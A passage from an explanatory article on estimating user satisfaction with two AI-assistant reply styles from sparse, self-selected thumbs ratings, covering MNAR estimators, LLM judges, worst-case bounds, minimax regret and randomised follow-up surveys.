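Miao and colleagues also construct a doubly robust estimator for this setting, but it protects against fewer mistakes than the MAR version. It tolerates an error in one of the two remaining models only if the operator correctly specifies how the odds of rating change with satisfaction. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) describes double robustness as far more challenging here than under MAR.

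### Cisco's test of priors on rating habits

An operator without a shadow variable may still have a rough idea of how users behave. Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested whether that is enough. They used a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and narrows it using the data.

The researchers drew 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four replies to each prompt, for a total of 20,000 replies. GPT-4 had scored every reply from 1 to 10, and they counted a score of 7 or more as good. They then used software to group the prompts into 18 topics by the similarity of their text. It couldn't place about half of the prompts, and dropping those left 10,232 replies. The true share of good replies was 62.5%.

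Next, they hid the scores and simulated users. In each topic, between 2% and 12% of good replies received a rating. Bad replies were up to ten times as likely to get one, with the multiple drawn at random for each topic. The simulated users were honest and talkative, rating 16.7% of replies overall. Morandi and Viswanathan compared several ways of recovering the true figure:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
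|---|---|---|
| Plain share of thumbs-up | 26% | – |
| Inverse weighting by topic | 38% | – |
| Bayesian model, MAR within each topic | 36% | 33–40% |
| Same r1 and r0 in every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| Separate r1 and r0 in each topic, vague priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| Separate r1 and r0 in each topic, informative priors | 55% | 38–72% |

The two methods that assume MAR correct for differences between topics, but not for the effect of satisfaction on whether users rate within each topic. The fourth method allows for that effect but assumes it is the same in every topic, and it overshoots. If the rating probabilities vary by topic, each topic has three unknowns but only two counts, so vague priors aren't enough to determine the answer. The last model uses informative priors on r1, centered on 7%, and on κ, centered on 2.5, but not on quality.

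They then varied the strength of the bias. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

| Largest possible κ | Plain share | Weighting by topic | Informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The priors help a lot when dissatisfied users rate more often. In the first row, satisfaction doesn't affect whether users rate within a topic, and the model does worse than making no correction because its priors make such an effect likely.

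The researchers tested the intervals by repeating the simulation 50 times at a maximum κ of 10, with new rating habits each time. The 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 runs for the model with informative priors and in none for the model that assumes MAR within topics. However, the intervals were typically 40 points wide for the first model, compared with 6 for the second. A 40-point interval can accurately reflect the uncertainty about one system's quality but is too wide to help choose between styles that differ by ten points.

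The test also favored the priors. The simulator drew response rates for good replies evenly between 2% and 12%, for an average of 7%, the center of the prior. It drew κ between 1 and 10 with a median of about 3.2, close to the prior's 2.5. Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated the 7% on the simulator. The result therefore shows that the method works when the operator's beliefs about users are roughly right. The simulator never produced a topic where dissatisfied users rated less often than satisfied ones, as they do in style B. An operator who applied a κ of 2.5 to both styles would correctly estimate satisfaction with A at 70% but wrongly estimate satisfaction with B at 88%.

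For real products, Morandi and Viswanathan recommend setting the priors from the percentages on a dashboard. If 5% of replies get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, they suggest assuming that quality is about 50%, which implies an r1 of 10% and a κ of 2. But combining those values with the same two percentages gives a quality of exactly 50%, which was the starting assumption, and the same would happen with any other pair of percentages. They say this is not circular because the priors are wide enough to allow for other levels of quality. They calculate that a quality between 30% and 70% would put κ anywhere from 0.9 to 4.7.

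How well a model fits the log doesn't help in choosing between models. On a standard test of predicting held-out topics, the best model almost tied with the one that assumed ratings were missing at random (MAR), even though the MAR model's estimate was off by 26 points. The researchers therefore recommend testing corrections on data where the true quality is known.

GPT-4's scores also stand in for users throughout. The experiment tests how well each method recovers those scores after a simulator has hidden most of them, and the researchers leave a test on a labeled production system to future work. Their evidence that the problem is severe in practice is the product with 34% raw quality and 83% after correction. That example comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), the company's own earlier description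 of the method, published to establish it as prior art. The correction itself produced the 83% figure, so the figure can't confirm that the correction was right.

### Letting a model judge fill the gaps

An operator might use a newer model to score every unrated reply in a real log, as GPT-4 can for every reply in an experiment. Because about 97% of replies are unrated, the satisfaction estimate would then come almost entirely from the model's scores rather than from users' ratings.

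In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether a model judge detects the problems users complain about. They collected real conversations in which the user's next message pointed out a problem with a reply. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, each rewrote the reply twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checked each rewrite against the complaint. It then chose the better of the two rewrites without seeing the complaint.

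The decisive cases are those where only the rewrite based on the complaint fixed the problem. A good judge should prefer that rewrite.

| | Rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash | Rewrites by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive cases | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred the reply that fixed the problem | 34% | 54% |
| Judge preferred the reply that didn't | 63% | 41% |
| Tie | 3% | 6% |

The 34% has a margin of error of about 6 points with this many cases, so the judge really did favor the unfixed replies in the first column. Rewrites made without the complaint tended to improve tone and formatting, and the researchers found the judge was biased towards such changes.

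The judge does better in general than these figures suggest, because the decisive cases are hard. When the researchers planted an error in a good reply and changed nothing else, the judge chose the original reply at least 96% of the time. It also did better in decisive cases with planted errors, choosing the fixed reply 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B.

The results on real conversations also depend on the first step, in which the same model decided whether a rewrite had fixed the problem. Agreement between human reviewers and the model on those decisions, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct choices.

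Even so, the experiment gives reason for caution about judging silent replies, because the judge has to notice problems without a user's complaint, as it did here. The judge is also likely to miss the same problems as the assistant. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's rewrites, it was right in 88% of cases where it could fix the planted error without help and in 72% where it needed the user's hint. A newer judge might notice more, but if the operator also uses the newer model to write the replies, the remaining errors will be harder to notice.

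Estimating the missing ratings of silent users also requires knowledge that this experiment left out. The researchers removed about half of the complaints, those that reflected one user's taste or circumstances, such as wanting a vegan recipe without having said so. Those users were also dissatisfied, but a judge reading the conversation up to that point could not have known.

When comparing styles, a judge's errors matter most if they differ between the styles. Suppose a judge approves 80% of the replies that satisfied users and 40% of those that didn't. If it fills in the silent cases, A scores 68% and B 64%, which is the right order. But if the judge is biased toward B's warmth and its approval rate for B's replies is ten points higher in both groups, B scores 74% and is wrongly ranked above A.

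### Using the judge as a shadow variable

The operator can use the ratings to correct for that bias by measuring how often the judge approves of replies with a thumbs-up and of replies with a thumbs-down, then applying the shortcut from the copying example. In style A, the judge approves of 68% of all replies, 80% of those with a thumbs-up and 40% of those with a thumbs-down, so the satisfied rate is (68 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 70%. In style B, the three figures are 74%, 90% and 50%, so the satisfied rate is 60%. The judge's bias toward B cancels out because it affects rated and silent replies equally.

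Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, develop this use of model judgments. Their method assumes only that, among users with the same true rating and recorded facts, the model's judgment is unrelated to whether the user rates. The judgment doesn't have to be accurate. If it carries too little information to determine a single average rating, as a yes-or-no verdict usually does for five-star ratings, the method finds the lowest and highest averages that fit the data. In experiments based on real customer-service conversations, these ranges were about 89% narrower than ranges computed without model judgments, and their midpoints had about 41% less error than estimates from older methods for MNAR ratings.

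The researchers checked the main assumption on their data and found that, once they knew the customer's actual rating, the judge's score added little or nothing to predictions of who would leave a rating. An assistant's operator can't run that check on silent users without asking them, and the assumption could plausibly fail. Furious users are more likely to rate than mildly disappointed ones, and the replies that infuriate them may have more obvious faults. Suppose that in style A the judge approves of only 30% of replies with a thumbs-down, but 40% of all replies that left users dissatisfied. The estimate would then be (68 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 76% instead of the correct 70%.

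## Deciding under uncertainty and collecting better ratings

Each way of estimating satisfaction depends on an assumption about silent users that can't be confirmed from the log. An operator who still has to choose a style can start with every pair of satisfied rates that fits the log, then work out how strong an assumption they would need to conclude that one style has the higher rate.

### What the log shows without assumptions

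The economist Charles Manski has worked on this kind of worst-case bound since the late 1980s. The satisfied rate is lowest if every silent user was dissatisfied and highest if every silent user was satisfied. For style A, 1.4% of replies got a thumbs-up and 97.1% got no rating, so the satisfied rate is between 1.4% and 98.5%. For style B, it is between 2.4% and 99.2%. Each range is as wide as the share of replies with no rating, so more traffic wouldn't narrow it.

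Election pollsters also have to deal with missing responses. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, reanalyse a national poll from summer 2024 in which only 1.4% of the voters contacted took part. The usual calculation put Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote at 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't answer, the estimate was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. The second margin is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, so it isn't a 95% interval. Weighting the respondents by age or education wouldn't reduce it, because the poll has no information about how non-respondents in each group would vote.

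According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 and gave them up because the results were so conservative. We can't use such bounds to choose between A and B here, but they show that nearly all the precision of any more precise figure from the same log comes from an assumption.

### Adding a limit on κ

An operator usually knows something about silent users. By the odds rule, the odds of satisfaction equal the odds of a thumbs-up multiplied by κ, so a limit on κ also limits the satisfied rate. The table shows the possible satisfied rates under four assumptions.

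| Assumption about κ | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% to 98.5% | 2.4% to 99.2% |
| Between 0.5 and 5 | 32% to 82% | 60% to 94% |
| Between 1 and 5 | 48% to 82% | 75% to 94% |
| Between 1 and 3 | 48% to 74% | 75% to 90% |

The second row is a large improvement on the first, but its ranges still overlap. In the last row the ranges don't overlap and B comes out ahead, but that conclusion is wrong because B's true κ is 0.5. An operator who assumed that dissatisfied users always rate at least as often as satisfied ones would have excluded that value before looking at the data.

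The poll estimate is just as sensitive to assumptions about non-respondents. Dominitz and Manski suppose that support for Trump was 0 to 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, as might happen if supporters of the trailing candidate were less willing to talk to pollsters. The estimate then falls to 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points, and Trump no longer leads.

*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways to set such limits. Analysts can assume as little as possible, ask subject experts, use a second dataset in which the reasons for missing outcomes are known, or show the results for a grid of limits. In the paper's invented medical example, about a fifth of outcomes are missing and the treatment truly raises a risk by 17 percentage points. Without further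 assumptions, the bounds on this effect run from −7 to 35 points. If the risk among patients with missing outcomes is between a third and three times that of the other patients, the bounds narrow to between 4 and 29 points, enough to show that the treatment does harm. With 97% of outcomes missing, limits this loose would rarely be enough to support a conclusion.

### Reporting the tipping point

An operator who can't defend any particular limit can instead report the tipping point, which is how far the assumption would have to fail before the choice changed. For the two styles, the tipping point is the ratio of 3.2 found earlier, and A is better only if its κ is more than 3.2 times B's.

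We can also express the same tipping point as the share of A's silent users who are satisfied. If B's silent users are as satisfied as its raters, A catches up once 76% of its silent users are satisfied, compared with 48% of its raters. Some readers will find this 28-point difference easier to judge than a ratio of ratios.

The tipping point of 3.2 also has sampling error. With a million replies per style, its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 3.3. With 10,000, it would run from 2.3 to 4.5, so B's lead would stop being statistically significant at a ratio of 2.3, well before it reversed. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which deals with patients' own reports of their health, recommends reporting both the point where an effect loses significance and the point where it disappears. In its simulated example, a treatment's benefit loses significance if non-responders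 in the treated group did 4.7 points worse than predicted, and disappears at 7.2 points.

The analysis must let κ differ between the two styles. An operator who varied a single κ for both would find B ahead every time and might call the result robust. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, present a method for stop-smoking trials that allows such differences. They estimate that about 80% of reports on these trials count everyone with a missing outcome as a smoker, much as Meta counted every reply without a heart as a failure.

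In one of their trials, 28% of outcomes were missing in the control group and 18% in the treatment group. If outcomes were missing at random, the odds of smoking with treatment were 0.72 times those without it. Under extreme assumptions that differed between the groups, this ratio ranged from 0.40 to 1.05. It stayed between 0.59 and 0.79 when missing participants' odds of smoking were between half and twice those of other participants. The same moderate assumption can reverse the choice between A and B. If silent users' odds of satisfaction were twice those of raters for A and half those of raters for B, A would satisfy 65% of users and B 60%.

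Morandi and Viswanathan similarly write that if the estimate changes dramatically as their prior moves within a plausible range, the data don't contain enough signal, whichever model the operator uses.

### Choosing a style anyway

Suppose the operator trusts only that κ is between 0.5 and 5 for each style, and must decide today. One rule, called minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It goes like this for the two styles:

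1. Find the most that B could win by. That is 93.8% − 31.8% = 61.9 points after rounding, and every reply in style A would lose that much.
2. Find the most that A could win by. That is 82.4% − 60% = 22.4 points, and every reply in style B would lose that much.
3. Use B for the share of replies that makes the two possible losses equal. That share is 61.9/(61.9 + 22.4), or about 73%.

| Choice | Largest possible loss per million replies | Loss in the example |
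|---|---|---|
| Always A | 619,300 | 0 |
| Always B | 223,500 | 100,000 |
| Each style half the time | 309,700 | 50,000 |
| B for 73% of replies | 164,200 | 73,500 |

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) sets out the general result, which Manski proved in 2007. With missing outcomes, the rule gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is better under every possible set of missing values. Otherwise it splits people at random between the two treatments. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that Manski and another economist, Jörg Stoye, have also analysed the choice with small samples. With no limit on κ, the rule would use B for 50.4% of replies, which is close to the coin flip in the two-worlds proof.

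Splitting the traffic limits the damage, but the operator in the example still loses 73,500 satisfied users per million replies for as long as the split continues. The split also keeps both styles in use, so the operator can continue comparing them.

One objection to the rule is that it depends entirely on the two most extreme cases, even if nobody believes in them. A Bayesian would weigh the cases by how likely they are. With Morandi and Viswanathan's prior for κ, applied independently to each style, the chance that A's κ is more than 3.2 times B's is only about 8%, so a Bayesian operator would use B for every reply. In the example that would be a mistake, but an operator who held those beliefs would be right to expect B to be better. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether the beliefs deserve that much trust, which can't be determined from the ratings.

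Adding an irrelevant option can also change how the rule chooses between the existing ones. Suppose the operator adds a third style that satisfies between 70% and 90% of users. The operator learns nothing new about A or B, but the rule would then drop A, which had been getting 27% of replies, and divide all replies between B (34%) and the new style (66%).

A random split also means that two people who ask the same thing can get different treatment. This matters more for medicines than for answer styles, although a company may have good reasons to want its assistant to behave consistently. An operator who especially fears large losses might choose a rule that minimises a different measure of regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) proposes squaring the regret before averaging it over possible samples, but its rules still split people between treatments.

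### How much the volunteered ratings are worth

If none of these choices is attractive, the operator needs better data. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, offers a way to measure how bad the existing data are. The error in the average of any sample is exactly the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation, across all replies, between satisfaction and whether the user rated the reply, f is the share of replies with a rating, and σ is the standard deviation of satisfaction. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance and shrinks as the population grows, but it need not shrink when users choose whether to rate.

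| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, ρ | −0.082 | 0.056 |
| √((1 − f)/f) | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Error in the thumbs-up share | −22 points | +15 points |
| Ratings per million replies | 29,000 | 32,000 |
| Random answers that would be equally accurate | about 4 | about 11 |

The last row shows Meng's effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen users whose answers would give an estimate with the same mean squared error. For style A, it would still be about 4 after ten million replies, or if everybody rated twice as often.

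Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between supporting Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. Even with a correlation this small, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as those of 400 people chosen at random. As the sample grows, the usual confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. Meng sums this up as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar problem in the 2024 election. One poll's estimates for Trump were within the normal margin of error in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but more than 10 standard errors from the true value in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. The thumbs-up share for style A is about 74 standard errors from the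 true value.

Some statistical software reports a different effective sample size, Kish's, which accounts only for the extra noise from unequal weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this measure ignores any bias that remains after weighting. For style A's ratings weighted by topic, Kish's figure is about 12,000. If dissatisfied users within each topic were 2.5 times as likely to rate, and the number of ratings from each topic stayed the same, Kish's figure would still be about 12,000, while Meng's would be about 10.

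*Big data, big problems* (2021) criticizes Meng's measure while defending a huge COVID-19 survey that had overestimated vaccination rates. The survey's designers accept that size doesn't guarantee accuracy, but they built the survey to catch sudden local changes, and they argue that Meng's measure doesn't show how well a survey does that. They also note that the measure covers only errors caused by who takes part.

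The value of thumbs also depends on what they are used for. If B's users had the same rating habits as A's, each style's ratings would estimate its own satisfied rate only about as accurately as four random answers. But the two errors would nearly cancel, so the estimated difference between the styles would be as accurate as one based on roughly 6,000 random answers per style. With the example's actual habits, the errors add up, and the comparison is only as accurate as one based on about three random answers per style. An operator can't calculate any of these figures from the log, because ρ depends on what the silent users thought.

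### How many random answers an operator needs

The alternative is to choose replies at random and ask the users who receive them whether they were satisfied. The table shows how many complete answers per style would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level.

| Satisfied rates | Answers needed per style |
|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 356 |
| 65% and 60% | 1,470 |
| 61% and 60% | 37,500 |

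Surveying about 350 randomly chosen people per style, if they all answered, would show which style more users like, which can't be determined from the 61,000 volunteered ratings. The operator should analyse the survey answers separately, because combining them with the volunteered ratings would barely change the totals. Adding 356 random answers to style A's thumbs, 249 of them positive, would move its thumbs-up share only from 48.3% to 48.5%.

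For a one-point difference the numbers are much less comfortable, and it is tempting to save money with a cheaper survey that many people ignore. Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data*, compare the two approaches. If a share p of people respond and N answers arrive, the largest possible mean squared error of a simple estimate, the midpoint of the worst-case range, is

¼ × [p²/N + (1 − p)²].

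Only the first part of the formula shrinks as answers accumulate, so with 2.9% of users rating, the error can't fall below 0.236. If everyone in a random sample of N users responds, the formula reduces to 1/(4N), which gives an error of 0.125 with only two users.

They turn this into a budget. Let c1 be the cost of an answer from the cheap survey and c2 the cost of one from the survey in which everyone responds. The better survey wins once the budget exceeds

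(c2 − p² × c1) / (1 − p)².

If cheap answers cost $0.10 with a 43% response rate and complete ones cost $5, the threshold is about $15, or three complete answers. With a 90% response rate to the cheap survey, it would be about $490. The reasoning goes back to a 1954 review of Alfred Kinsey's research on male sexual behaviour, in which Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey argued for spending far more to interview one person who had declined than to find a new subject. Interviewing a new subject reduces only the random error, while interviewing someone who had declined also reduces the largest possible bias.

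The formula gives cheap surveys little value because it makes no assumptions about the people who don't respond. One example is the randomised request described earlier, which 40% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied ones answered. It correctly put A about ten points ahead of B, yet by the worst-case standard even unlimited answers of this kind are worth about three complete ones. In *More data or better data*, a blog post about the same research, Dominitz and Manski (2018) accept that people who prefer another criterion may reject their findings. They consider it a virtue that the method requires researchers to say what they want to optimise.

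A large volunteered sample can sometimes be more accurate than a small survey. Meng compares a survey that samples 1% of a population and gets a 60% response rate with a self-reported dataset that covers 80% of the population. The larger dataset is more accurate unless its ρ, the correlation between whether people respond and what their answer would be, is more than about 26 times the survey's. But an assistant's ratings cover around 3% of replies, far below the 80% in Meng's example.

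### Running a randomised request

An operator can get most of the benefit of a complete survey without persuading everyone to answer the first time:

1. Select the reply when the user's prompt arrives, before the assistant has written anything. Selecting only among finished replies would leave out broken ones and could put B ahead, as discarding records did.
2. Keep refusals, broken tool calls and replies that a safety filter stopped. Those users need a request too, even if it has to appear on an error page.
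3. Save a row for everyone selected, with the style, whether the request appeared, and what happened next. Someone who closed the window first still counts as a non-responder.
4. Ask every user the same question at the same point.
5. Choose a random part of the non-responders and try much harder to reach them, perhaps with a payment or a message from a person.
6. Report the response rate for each style at both stages, as a share of everyone selected.

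The fifth step reduces the bias most. The table covers 1,000 requests per style, using the response rates from the survey above and a follow-up that reaches one in three non-responders.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first request | 430 | 440 |
| Satisfied among them | 280 (65%) | 240 (55%) |
| Non-responders followed up | 190 of 570 | 187 of 560 |
| Satisfied among them | 140 (74%) | 120 (64%) |
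| Combined estimate | 70% | 60% |

Each person in the follow-up represents three non-responders, so the estimate for style A is (280 + 3 × 140)/1,000. The standard error of the difference between the styles is about three points, which gives roughly a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

Some people won't answer the follow-up either. If a fifth of those asked stayed silent, ratings would still be missing for about 11% of each style's users. The worst-case ranges would be 62% to 73% for A and 53% to 64% for B, which barely overlap. Without any follow-up, they would be 28% to 85% for A and 24% to 80% for B.

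A follow-up can also directly test a common assumption, such as that people who drop out of smoking trials are smoking. Jackson and colleagues' paper on smoking trials describes one trial in which researchers telephoned participants who had missed appointments and found that all of them had gone back to smoking, so counting missing people as smokers was correct for that trial. The same paper recommends recording why outcomes are missing. This matters for an assistant because a missing rating is closer to a random loss when the rating request never loaded than when the user read and dismissed it.

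### What the requests cost

Requests for ratings interrupt people, and some will like the assistant less as a result. For styles A and B, this hardly matters. Even if each of the 2,000 requests turned a satisfied user into a dissatisfied one, choosing A over B would make up for the loss within 20,000 replies.

Detecting a one-point difference takes 37,500 answers per style, or about 174,000 requests at a 43% response rate, and the better style satisfies only 10,000 more users per million replies. If every request made a satisfied user dissatisfied, the operator would need more than 17 million replies to break even. If one in twenty did, fewer than a million would be enough. An operator with little traffic may reasonably decide that a difference this small isn't worth measuring.

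Limiting requests to one per person each month would reduce the annoyance but would also make each reply to a heavy user less likely to be selected. The operator should record each reply's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly, or the result will describe the average user instead of the average reply.

Following up also requires the operator to keep a link between a person and a conversation for days or weeks. The operator can limit this by storing only the style, the answer and a temporary identifier, and deleting the identifier when the follow-up ends. It must exclude users who have opted out of having their conversations used this way. If they make up a tenth of users, the operator can report results for only the other nine-tenths, or for everyone with worst-case ranges about ten points wider.
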